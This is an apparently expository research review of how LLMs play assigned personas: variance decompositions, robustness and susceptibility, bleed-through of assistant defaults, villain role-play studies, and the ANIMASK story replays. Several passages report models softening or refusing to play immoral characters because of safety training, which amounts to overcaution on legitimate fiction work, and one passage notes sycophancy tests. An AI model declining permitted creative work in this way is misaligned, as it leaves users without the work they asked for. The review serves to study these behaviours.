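*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used "persona effect" in a different sense. It compared how well models estimated individual people's annotations with and without a persona in the prompt, so a persona helped if it brought the model's answers closer to a real person's. In a crossed design, the persona effect is large whenever the character changes the answers a lot, even in the wrong direction.

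A persona's effect also depends on the task. De Duro and colleagues cite findings that personas have only a limited effect on how models label texts but explain a sizeable share of the variance when models answer surveys about themselves. They therefore expected strong persona effects in their own questionnaires.

In the later study by Ahn and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with full personas recovered only 4.4% of the differences between people, and the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 2.2% and 2.8%. These results are consistent with a persona share of 92% in another experiment, because persona share describes differences among a model's characters, while recovery compares the characters with people.

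### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used many more personas in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had 15 models answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each of 100 personas, one item at a time, with 10 repeats of each, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. The models gave ratings from 0 to 5 at a temperature of 0.1, which makes most answers nearly deterministic.

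They summarize each model with two numbers. For persona *p* and item *q*, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating over the repeats and $\sigma_{pq}$ its standard deviation. Moral robustness is the inverse of the average standard deviation:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \text{average of } \sigma_{pq} \text{ over personas and items}$$

Moral susceptibility measures how much the personas differ from one another:

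$$S = \text{average of } \tau_q \text{ over items}, \qquad \tau_q = \text{standard deviation of } \mu_{pq} \text{ over personas}$$

A model has high robustness if the same character gives the same answer each time, and high susceptibility if different characters give different answers.

| Model | Robustness | Average standard deviation | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
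| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 33 times as high as DeepSeek V3 on robustness, but the score is an inverse, which exaggerates the gap. DeepSeek's score is about what one would get if, for every combination of persona and item, one answer in ten were off by a single point. Claude's score is about what one would get if there were only one such answer in every 34 combinations. Both models give fairly repeatable answers at this temperature, and Claude's are almost perfectly repeatable.

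Model family (the maker's product line) explains 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness. Susceptibility varies little, with the highest value 1.6 times the lowest, and doesn't differ significantly, in the statistical sense, by family. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness and pre-training mainly determines susceptibility.

The result for robustness is striking, because sorting 15 models into six families at random would explain about 36% of the variance on average. But the data don't establish that post-training is the cause, because models in one family usually also share much of their pre-training data and the software that serves them. Family also explains 54% of the variance in susceptibility, but 15 models are too few to tell whether that is due to chance. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would test the explanation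 directly, but all 15 models in the study are post-trained.

Robustness measures repeatability, so high robustness doesn't rule out bleed-through. A model that ignored every persona and gave the assistant's answer in every run would have a standard deviation of zero and infinite robustness, although its characters would consist entirely of bleed-through. Models A and B could likewise have identical robustness, since B's villain might score 2.7 in every run.

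Susceptibility comes closer to what the tester wants, because a pull toward a default brings the characters' scores closer together and so lowers susceptibility. In the invented example, susceptibility is 1.14 for A and 0.65 for B, the same ratio as their slopes. But it is hard to interpret without targets. If Gemini 2.5 Flash played the 100 personas exactly right, GPT-4o Mini's lower susceptibility would imply a λ of about 0.36. If Gemini turned them into caricatures, GPT-4o Mini might be the accurate one. Like alpha, both numbers are also unaffected by anything a model adds equally to every character.

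Costa and colleagues suggest that Claude has a better-calibrated picture of how each persona reasons about morality because its training has a model criticize its own answers against written principles. That is possible, but steady answers alone aren't evidence of good calibration.

Refusals also affect the comparison. If a model playing a persona never gave a valid rating for even one item, the researchers dropped that persona for that model. The set of personas therefore differs somewhat between models, and a model that refuses to play the most extreme characters could look less susceptible than it is.

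The same data could support a better test of whether models pull characters toward their own defaults. Without a persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 0.83 on purity and GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 3.52, on either side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5. If there is such a pull, the same personas should score lower on purity with Gemini than with GPT-4.1 Nano. A tendency to choose middling answers would not predict this difference. Costa and colleagues have published the ratings for each persona and model, so anyone could run this test.

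### Attention on a simulated social network

The model hardly mattered in the ADHD experiment. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, where they measured how much attention characters attract. They built a small social network in which language models wrote posts and commented on one another's. Each persona came from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts.

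The researchers assigned each persona to one model per run and rotated the assignments in later runs, so that different models played the same personas. They ran 214 simulations with two, three or four models at a time, drawn from five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters. No prompt mentioned which model was writing. Without a limit on posting, GLM-4 produced most of the posts and collected comments through volume alone, so the software temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting when they had written well over their share.

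The outcome was the number of comments an agent received per post:

| Models in the network | Model share | Persona share | Model, cross-validated | Persona, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

For the cross-validated figures, the researchers fitted the regression on four fifths of the data and used it to predict the rest. Holding out data matters more for personas because, with 43 of them, the regression can more easily fit chance patterns. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for everybody. In the four-model networks, knowing the persona therefore didn't help predict an agent's comments.

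OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted more comments than any other model in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small played it than when gpt-oss-20b did.

The rise from 10.2% to 31.7% is less straightforward, because an agent's comments also depend on which models it competes with. When Roytburg and Ippolito counted an agent's own model and its competitors together, models explained 27.8% of the variance in two-model networks, 26.7% in three-model networks and 31.7% in four-model networks, a much smaller rise. The main four-model runs all used the same four models, so the competition never changed and the analysis attributed the whole effect to the agent's own model. These runs also always included gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least attractive models. Larger networks may well make models matter more,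 but part of the increase probably comes from how the experiment divided the variance.

The personas did affect what the models wrote. A simple classifier using words and letter sequences identified the persona behind a post or comment 33% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, and identified the model 92% of the time. Once the researchers included the length and style of the posts in their predictions, the model and the persona each added at most 1%, so gpt-oss seems to attract comments because of how it writes.

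Engagement isn't a personality trait, and these percentages don't directly describe inventory scores. A biography doesn't specify how many comments a persona should receive, so there is no target from which to calculate λ. The audience was the same language models, whose tastes may differ from people's. The researchers also didn't choose the personas to differ in popularity, which makes them more like the three office workers than like the villain and the nurse. The study shows that a character can be recognizable in what a model writes even when the model influences how others respond more than the character does.

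### Situations and ways of speaking

The crossed design can include more than characters and models. Interactionists, for example, would want situations as another factor.

In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had models play police officers in situational judgment tests, which describe a problem at work and ask what the respondent would do. Every scenario offered six reasonable actions, one for each trait in the HEXACO personality model. The personas combined a demographic profile with one of eight types, such as a tough cop or a lazy officer.

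The persona accounted for 3.75% of the variance in the choices and the scenario for 38.93%, leaving 57.32% that neither accounted for. The persona effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the persona labels rarely produced an effect as large (*p* = 0.002).

The persona share of under 4% includes only an officer's average tendency over all scenarios, so it can understate how much the characters mattered. If one officer is bold in a car chase and timid with a supervisor, and another is the opposite, their averages may be the same, and the difference between them is counted in the remaining 57%. Yost and colleagues call the persona share a conservative lower bound for this reason. They also argue that the remainder is not mostly noise, because they asked for every choice five times and kept the most common answer, and only 5.3% of cases ended in a tie. But a three-to-two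 split doesn't count as a tie, so some noise could remain.

The exact percentages are also open to doubt because they seem to depend on how the traits were numbered. Yost and colleagues coded the six traits alphabetically, from 0 for agreeableness to 5 for openness, and appear to have calculated the variance from those codes. Choosing openness instead of agreeableness would then count as a bigger change than choosing conscientiousness instead of agreeableness. An analysis of how often each officer chose each trait would avoid this problem. The breakdown also has no term for the model, so it can't show whether another model would play the same officers differently.

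Nagao and colleagues also varied speaking style in their experiment with trait instructions and roles, which showed how strongly a job in a shop can affect GPT-5.2's apparent personality. The prompt asked for emotional expression, rational expression or neither. Six trait conditions, three roles and three styles made 54 combinations, and for each one they generated 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese.

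Style affected the ratings of some traits more than the trait instruction did. In the full English experiment, style accounted for 41% of the variance in rated conscientiousness, while the instruction to be conscientious accounted for 7%. For agreeableness, the figures were 40% and 12%. Asking for an emotional style made GPT-5.2 seem kinder and less conscientious even when the prompt assigned no trait.

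Their results also show that a factor's share of the variance depends on what else the experiment varies. The instruction to be open accounted for 25% of the variance in rated openness when the role changed and the style stayed fixed, and 73% when the style changed and the role stayed fixed. The instruction was the same in both analyses, but its share was smaller in the first because role affects openness much more than style does.

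In the neuroticism ratings, the top of the scale produced an interaction. Every chat with an instruction to be neurotic got the maximum rating in all three styles, so style could make a difference only in chats without that instruction. In the analysis, this appears as an interaction that accounts for 7% of the variance. On a longer scale, the emotional style might have raised ratings both with and without the instruction.

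The experiment can't estimate a model effect because GPT-5.2 was the only speaker. Its scores also come from a judge instead of an inventory. Scores from a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a correlation with the first judge's of 0.90 on neuroticism but only 0.50 on agreeableness.

Having several models generate the dialogues would complete the crossed design, but the judge could then mistake a model's writing style for a character's personality. If one model usually writes warmly and emotionally, a judge may rate all its characters as agreeable, even if their inventory answers are harsh. A tester can check for this by having every model play the same unremarkable clerk in the same conversation. If the judge rates one model's clerk as much kinder than the others, it will probably overrate the kindness of that model's villain too.

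## Finding the model's default traits in a character's answers and choices

Suppose Llama, playing Tony Soprano, forgives a debt that the Soprano of the television series would have collected by force. Llama has played him wrongly, but the mistake could have several causes, and bleed-through is only one of them. It means that default traits of the model or its assistant persona appear in the character's answers or actions, so a tester can't establish it without knowing those defaults. The test needs three results:

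- the character's own level, from a source outside the model
- the model's no-persona default on the same item or decision
- the model's result in character

An in-character result is evidence of bleed-through if it differs from the character's own trait level in the direction of the model's default. Suppose Llama, playing Soprano, forgives a debt that the character would collect. If Llama also forgives the debt without the persona, its Soprano has moved toward the default. If Llama demands the money without the persona, something else made its Soprano lenient.

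A model's default can be less kind than the character it plays. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 4.13 for agreeableness without a character and 4.76 as Mahatma Gandhi, so bleed-through would make Gandhi less agreeable. A tester who looks only at villains can't tell a pull toward the default from a tendency to make every character nicer. The test also can't detect bleed-through where character and default agree, because a gentle nurse and a gentle assistant give the same answers.

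### Other explanations for a mild villain

At least four other things can make a villain too mild, and each predicts something that bleed-through doesn't.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Thin persona text | The trait drifts only where the text leaves it open | Add a sentence that settles the trait, then repeat the test |
| Weak acting | Errors go in many directions, and complex heroes suffer too | Compare villains with equally complex good characters |
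| Refusal training | Only harmful lines soften, and a petty or lazy character stays petty or lazy | Use harmless items and count refusals |
| Preference for the middle of the scale | Saints and villains both move toward the midpoint | Use a trait on which the default is far from the midpoint |

The effects of refusal training are the hardest to separate from those of the assistant persona, because developers instil both in post-training. The difference still matters to a tester, because an agreeable assistant persona would soften even a vain or stingy character, which a model that only avoids harmful text could play well.

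One way to check a model's acting is to ask it to predict the character's answers instead of giving them in character. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, did something close to this with 12 models and a 62-item political test. They gave each model a set of moral views, either as its own or as those of another person whose answers it had to predict. Changing the views from anti-utilitarian to utilitarian moved the political score by an average of 3.67 points when the views were the model's own and 5.37 when they were someone else's. The shift was also larger when the views were someone else's for five of the other six moral values, though for fairness the two figures were nearly equal (8.62 and 8.65).

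A default that restrains the model's first-person answers would explain this, but so would a tendency to stereotype other people. The comparison would be more direct with Soprano. If Llama predicts that he would collect the debt but forgives it when playing him, we can rule out ignorance of the character as the reason.

### Role-playing villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 model versions on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. A language model then listed the inconsistencies in each portrayal and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The fidelity score started at 5. It fell by half a point for each point of severity, plus a little more for the worst inconsistency, and rose slightly with the number of turns the character spoke.

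Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish but not really malicious. Whether the prompt was in the first or third person made little difference, and letting models reason before they answered didn't raise fidelity for villains (2.57 with reasoning, 2.59 without).

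Yi and colleagues attribute the penalties to safety training, partly because negative traits had the largest average penalty, 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, "hypocritical", "deceitful" and "selfish" had penalties above 3.5. But loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.33 for cruel villains. Loyalty hardly conflicts with an assistant's training, so some of the penalties must have another cause.

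One example from Yi and colleagues shows that a portrayal can fail without moving toward the assistant. In the scene, two scheming rulers meet and try to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults, shoving and threats. They suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression, which may be right. But shouting and shoving aren't typical of the default Claude either. The study establishes that models play villains worse than heroes, but without measuring each model's default, it can't establish that the portrayals move toward the assistant persona.

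Choices between a role's values and conventional morality raise a similar problem. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which the two conflict. Most models favored morality. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the role in only 13% of the dilemmas and GPT-5.1 in 25%. But five models, including GPT-4.1 (59%) and Kimi K2 (56%), sided with the role more often than not. The preference for morality changed little between easy and hard dilemmas.

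Lai and colleagues interpret low figures as a failure to act on the role's values, but they had GPT-4o write those values to oppose the moral ones. In one scenario, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor breach that would delay an urgent shipment. Many real compliance officers would report it, so an honest choice may be in character. The main results also include no run without the role, so they don't show whether a given model would have made the same choice anyway.

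### Changing only the character's morals

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, come closer to isolating the cause. They wrote 211 profiles in a common format, about half of them for immoral characters, and had five open models play the characters. The profiles averaged 550 to 620 words and contained about as much information for immoral characters as for moral ones, so a lack of detail can't explain much of any difference between the two groups. Role-playing quality depended little on whether the model already knew the character or on how the profile was laid out.

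Models scored much lower when more of the characters were immoral. In scenes with several characters, GPT-4o gave DeepSeek-V3.2 an average score of 44.8 when at most one of the three characters was immoral and 35.6 when two or three were. The other models' averages fell by 5.9 to 8.4 points.

The researchers then rewrote the same profiles with the opposite morals. For the largest Qwen model, turning moral characters immoral lowered the score by 22.2 points, while turning immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. The difference may come from the rewriting itself, which can make a profile less coherent in either direction. If rewriting lowers the score equally in both directions, it accounts for about 9 points and morality for about 13. The corresponding estimates for DeepSeek are about 9 and 11. Morality would still matter a good deal, but less than the 22-point drop suggests.

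The most informative comparison is between two versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model, from before and after its developers trained it on preferences between answers. Fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, while fidelity to immoral ones fell from 13.4 to 7.0. A general lack of acting skill doesn't explain why only fidelity to immoral characters fell. The earlier version had already been trained on example conversations, so it isn't a base model, but the comparison does link the drop to a particular step of post-training.

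Jun and colleagues also recovered part of the loss without retraining. At each step, they computed the model's scores for the next fragment of text twice, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed, and exaggerated the difference:

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

With α set to 1, fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small. The weights had not changed, so these models could evidently play the characters better than they normally did. Qwen's fidelity to moral characters also rose, by 2.5 points, so some of the gain comes from stressing the profile in general.

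After the change, a safety classifier flagged 0.7% of the lines Qwen wrote for immoral characters, up from 0.3%. The increase would probably have been larger if the model had mostly been leaving out dangerous material. The result fits a broader tendency to avoid being unpleasant, though immoral profiles also contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write.

As more immoral characters joined a scene, models still portrayed traits such as extraversion and agreeableness fairly well, but they became much worse at portraying the characters' goals and moral views. This is worrying for anyone who uses personality inventories, because a Big Five test could give a villain the right scores even though the model had changed his goals.

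### Traits assigned by number

Villains differ from the assistant in many ways at once, which makes them an awkward test. Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, changed one Big Five trait at a time. They told four models their level on the trait, from 1 to 5, and had them answer questions about their preferences and outlook in up to five sentences. GPT-4o then rated the trait in each text, and people rated a sample of 288 texts as a check.

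Several models wrote agreeable texts even when the prompt asked for low agreeableness, and most wrote calm texts when it asked for high neuroticism. Nearly half of the neuroticism texts contained no sign of the trait. These errors are in the direction of an assistant's usual profile, and Molchanova and colleagues suggest the assistant role as the cause. But they didn't measure the four models' defaults in the same texts.

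Their results are evidence against a preference for the middle of the scale. When the prompt asked for a middling level of a trait, the texts often leaned in the same direction as the model's other errors. If the model had merely been avoiding extremes, it should have been most accurate at middling levels.

Extraversion would be a good trait to test next. Claude 3 Haiku's texts were strongly introverted regardless of the prompt, while GPT-3.5 wrote extraverted texts in almost half the cases where it was prompted for introversion. A single assistant profile shared by both models can't produce both errors. Bleed-through would explain both if Claude's measured default were introverted and GPT-3.5's extraverted.

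The neuroticism result is the least certain, because GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human average by 1.77 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The questions may also have given an anxious character little to be anxious about.

The same models showed much less of this pull on a 44-item questionnaire, though none separated high and low levels cleanly on every trait. The questionnaire was easier because a model told that its agreeableness is low only has to match that instruction to a statement about being rude. In free text, it has to generate what a disagreeable person would say about hobbies or plans, which leaves more room for its usual manner.

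Some questionnaires show no pull at all, as with DeepSeek's characters in the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues.

### A coin flip in someone else's message

Predicting a coin flip doesn't require portraying a personality, so acting skill is not a factor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it. In one version, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

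The experiment has the three things a test of bleed-through needs. A fair coin lands heads half the time, Anthropic had already measured which tasks Claude likes and dislikes as an assistant, and the continuations favoured whichever side gave the assistant the task it preferred. This held across 50 versions, which paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails, so a preference for the word "heads" can't explain the result. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, so the preference appeared in post-training.

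Refusal training remains a possible cause. The disliked task in the published example is dangerous, and the same model always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax. A version with two harmless tasks, one of which Claude finds dull, would help distinguish a preference from an aversion to harmful text.

Marks and colleagues offer three interpretations that cover more than refusals. The network itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant prefers. The third interpretation, which they call persona leakage, is that post-training made the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps including all its other characters.

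Only persona leakage in this sense would directly affect an inventory answered as Soprano. The coin experiment shows that the assistant's tastes can influence text outside its replies. It doesn't show that the user's character has taken on those tastes, because the user in the message doesn't decide how the coin lands. Nor do the assistant's tastes influence all text, since post-trained models usually continue ordinary documents much as base models do.

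### Removing the persona in the middle of a story

Persona removal can be applied to a single choice as easily as to a questionnaire item. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to 3,846 choices in simulated stories. They took 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the models showed any memory of them. They cut each story off a little over halfway through, and a language model turned the text up to that point into a description of the world and a detailed card for each main character, with traits, values, relationships, private knowledge and goals.

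One of six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen3.7-Plus) then plays all the main characters from that point on. Other models, which stay the same throughout, play the minor characters and determine the consequences of actions and when the story has ended. Running 40 stories with each of the six models gave 240 replays.

The replays were flatter than the original stories. Of the 40 originals, 39 resolved their central conflict, but only seven replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

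Zhang and colleagues also ran the stories on GPT-5.5 without any character cards. On a seven-point scale for how close the central conflict was to being settled, these replays averaged 2.16 points below the originals, compared with about 1.59 below when GPT-5.5 had the cards. Adding the cards closed only about a quarter of the gap. The remaining gap suggests a strong pull toward the default but may overstate it, because 102 of the 240 replays ran out of rounds while the story was still moving, and some of those conflicts might have been settled later. The acting instructions also described caution, waiting and de-escalation as acceptable and included the line "Never add drama for its own sake". Different instructions might have produced livelier stories from the same models.

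The individual choices give a closer view. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked out moments at which a character made a decision with consequences, then placed actions on a five-step scale:

- *yield*: give way or drop a plan
- *hold*: wait or avoid acting
- *press*: pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating
- *oppose*: openly refuse, accuse or challenge
- *cross*: use force, threats, theft or deception, or break a rule

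For each decision, the judge read the card and the situation without seeing what the character did, and chose the best-fitting label. It could add one neighbouring label if the card clearly supported it. These one or two labels are the implied set, *I*. The judge also labelled the character's actual action, *y*, and a no-persona action, *y*⁰, which the researchers got by replacing the card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and repeating the request. The name, location, factual memories and story so far stayed in the prompt.

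In one story, Lady Isolde Varne refuses to let two restorers leave her manor with their pay. In GPT-5.5's replay, she orders them into separate rooms. The card of one restorer, Caspar, stresses loyalty to his companion, so the judge put only *oppose* in the implied set. Caspar refused to be separated. With the card removed, he walked toward the room as directed while looking for exits, which the judge labelled *press*. The persona had changed his choice to the one his card implied.

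### What the persona changed

Zhang and colleagues summarize the decisions with two rates:

$$\text{adherence} = \Pr[y \in I], \qquad \text{efficacy} = \Pr[y \in I \text{ and } y^0 \neq y]$$

Adherence is how often the action fits the card. Efficacy is how often the action fits the card and also differs from what the model does without one. The four cells sort decisions by whether they fit the card and whether they differ from what the model does without it. The percentages are ranges across the six models, and some are calculated from rounded figures.

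| | Action fits the card | Action doesn't fit the card |
|---|---|---|
| Same label without the card | Adhere-but-empty: 64 to 76% | Overridden: 6 to 11% |
| Different label without the card | Adhere-and-effective: 7 to 18% | Neither: 6 to 9% |

Only the overridden cell counts as bleed-through, because there the character departs from the card and does what the model does by default. The much larger adhere-but-empty cell is overlap. In about 75% of decisions, the model's default already fitted the card, so we can't tell from those choices whether the model was following it. Reporting only adherence, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, would make the personas look far more influential than the evidence supports.

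| Model | Fits with the card | Fits without the card | Efficacy | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% | 8% |

Some of the differences that efficacy counts are probably due to chance. Zhang and colleagues sampled each action only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so two samples from the same prompt could have received different labels. They argue that broad labels remove most of this noise, but they didn't check this by repeating the requests with the card in place.

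Subtracting the second column of percentages from the first is safer, because chance differences in both directions largely cancel. By this measure, the card raises the share of fitting actions by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and by 2 for Gemini. Gemini's default fitted the cards more often to begin with, so its smaller increase doesn't necessarily make it the worst at acting in character. The models also faced different decisions, because each model's earlier choices had shaped its story.

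Zhang and colleagues conclude that models set a ceiling on how far characters will go. The figures for each label, pooled over the models, support this only in part:

| Best-fitting label | Action is weaker | Action has this label | Action is stronger | Default has this label | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yield | 0% | 67% | 33% | 59% | 4.5% |
| hold | 3% | 69% | 28% | 66% | 6.8% |
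| press | 3% | 86% | 11% | 80% | 52.9% |
| oppose | 8% | 85% | 7% | 70% | 18.3% |
| cross | 20% | 80% | 0% | 66% | 17.5% |

When a card implied crossing a line, characters across all six models did something milder 20% of the time, and GPT-5.5's characters did so 36% of the time. Acting as their default selves, the six models did something milder than the card implied 34% of the time, so the softening moves characters toward the default.

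But *cross* is the top of the scale, so every error there has to be a milder action. At the bottom, characters whose cards implied giving way did something stronger 33% of the time. Across all decisions, actions were stronger than the best-fitting label about 10% of the time and weaker about 7% of the time. A preference for *press*, the middle label, would produce the same errors at both ends. There is therefore fairly good evidence of caution about lies, threats and violence, but not of caution in the characters' behaviour in general.

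### Isolde's perfect interviews

Between scenes, the researchers interviewed the characters to check that each persona was still present. They asked nine questions, such as what matters most to the character and what it would do in an emergency, at five points in each replay. The judge started from 100 and deducted points for answers that contradicted the card. Each model averaged between 87 and 96 for knowledge, relationships and traits. Depending on the model, 66% to 83% of characters passed the full check, and the decision figures use only the 2,824 choices those characters made.

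Claude Sonnet 5, playing Isolde, scored 100 on traits in all five interviews, each time affirming her card's claim that her own supremacy comes before any moral restraint. But at a decision where the card implied a forceful action, it chose a more cautious one, as it also did without the card. Its interview answers matched the card, so misreading the character can't explain the choice, and the match with the model's default suggests bleed-through. The evidence is weak, however, because this decision was sampled only once with the card and once without.

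Isolde's case fits a wider pattern in which personas were no more likely to change the model's choices when the character described itself more accurately. Across characters, the rank correlation between the interview score for traits and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model.

Self-description and action may still be related. Most interview scores were close to the maximum, which makes a correlation hard to detect, and some characters had only three labelled decisions. Efficacy also depends on how much the character differs from the model's default, so a kind and careful character would have low efficacy even if the model played it flawlessly.

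The characters who failed the interview check are more informative because they scored lower. Under DeepSeek, the persona changed 18% of choices both for characters who passed and for those who failed. Under GPT-5.5, it changed 18% for those who passed and 22% for those who failed. An interview requires much the same of a model as an inventory does, so a near-perfect in-character score wouldn't have identified the characters whose personas changed their choices most.

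### How much of the character the default still contains

The no-persona action comes from the assistant persona, but with the story still in context. That context includes the character's name and memories, along with everything the character has said so far, which the model wrote with the card in place. If Caspar has defended his companion for twelve rounds, the model may continue to have him do so without being told that he is loyal. The choice then falls in the adhere-but-empty cell, even though the character's persona indirectly produced it.

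The replays that never had cards show how much a story can reveal by itself. When the researchers interviewed GPT-5.5's characters in those replays and graded them against the missing cards, the scores still averaged about 79.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound on the share of choices that the persona changed, and adherence as an upper bound. For Claude Sonnet 5, the true share would be between 16% and 83%, though random variation could mean it is below 16%. The claim that personas change fewer than one choice in five covers only the changes that removing the persona at the last moment can detect.

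The judge adds further uncertainty. Three of the researchers labelled 300 decisions, and the judge agreed with their majority about as well as they agreed with one another, or better. But the researchers themselves agreed only moderately on what a card implied (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the subset used to check efficacy, the score was 0.18 with human labels and 0.25 with the judge's. The researchers deliberately included many disagreements in that subset, so neither number estimates efficacy for the whole study, but the gap suggests that the judge overstates the persona's effect.

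Five labels also hide many differences. For example, *press* covers both a Caspar who negotiates with Isolde and one who goes along with her by walking toward the room she has chosen. A persona could change whom a character trusts, or why, without changing any of the labels.

A tester can improve on a single removal of the persona with modest extra effort. For each decision, the model should act 20 times with the persona, 20 times without it, and then another 20 times with it. Comparing the two batches with the persona shows how often the label changes by chance. If randomly paired actions from those two batches differ 15% of the time, and pairs of one action with the persona and one without it differ 25% of the time, only the extra 10 points are evidence that the persona matters. Running some stories without the persona from the start shows how much of its influence had already passed into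 the story's history.

Before running the model in character, the tester can have people read the card and say what the character would do in each situation, and can record what the model does by default. Where the two answers match, the test can't detect bleed-through. A few dozen decisions on which they clearly differ, including some where the character is gentler than the assistant, are more useful than thousands on which any polite model would do the same thing.

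## Checking in-character answers against behaviour

If Llama's Soprano has a low agreeableness score, he should also be less kind than other characters when Llama acts as him. Accurate self-descriptions don't guarantee this. In ANIMASK, characters who described themselves more accurately were no more likely to make choices that their personas had changed. A tester who wants to predict behaviour from an inventory score needs a separate task in which the character has to act.

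### Choosing a task and a direction

The task should have a known link to the trait in people. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested its tasks on human participants first. Each participant filled in a Big Five inventory, read short scenarios, answered each with a number from 0 to 99 (how many points to give away, for example) and explained the choice in about 50 words. A language model then scored the choice and the explanation together. The researchers reworked tasks whose scores didn't correlate with the intended trait, and after three rounds they had 11 that did. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These are probably a little too high, because the tasks were selected by their correlations in samples of 47 or 94 people.

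A task that depends on ability is a poor choice for this check. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave simulated people a cognitive reflection test, a set of four puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In three of its runs, 49 to 82% of the simulated people solved all four, compared with 8% of real people. If an impulsive character never gives the tempting answer, the result mostly reflects the model's skill at puzzles.

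The tester should write down which way they expect the behaviour to differ before the first run. For Soprano, the prediction might be that he demands repayment of a debt more often than Gandhi does, and more often than Llama does without a persona. Otherwise, either result can seem to fit the character, since a Soprano who forgives the debt may be buying loyalty.

The inventory and the task should use the same persona text, in the same part of the prompt, but in separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* shows why the conversations should be separate. It asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task and then gave them the task. Intentions about yielding to other people's opinions correlated with actual yielding at 0.47 when both were in one conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. In the shared conversation, the models were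 apparently acting on the questionnaire, which was still in their context.

### The Personality Illusion

The best-known test of this kind is by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They measured the Big Five and self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals, and used four tasks adapted from psychology:

| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
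|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where some cards carry penalties | number of cards |
| Social bias | matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | strength of the stereotype |
| Honesty | answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice | accuracy of the confidence, and agreement between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposite opinion | whether the answer changes |

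They took the expected directions from research on people. Self-regulated people take fewer risks, for example, and agreeable people conform more.

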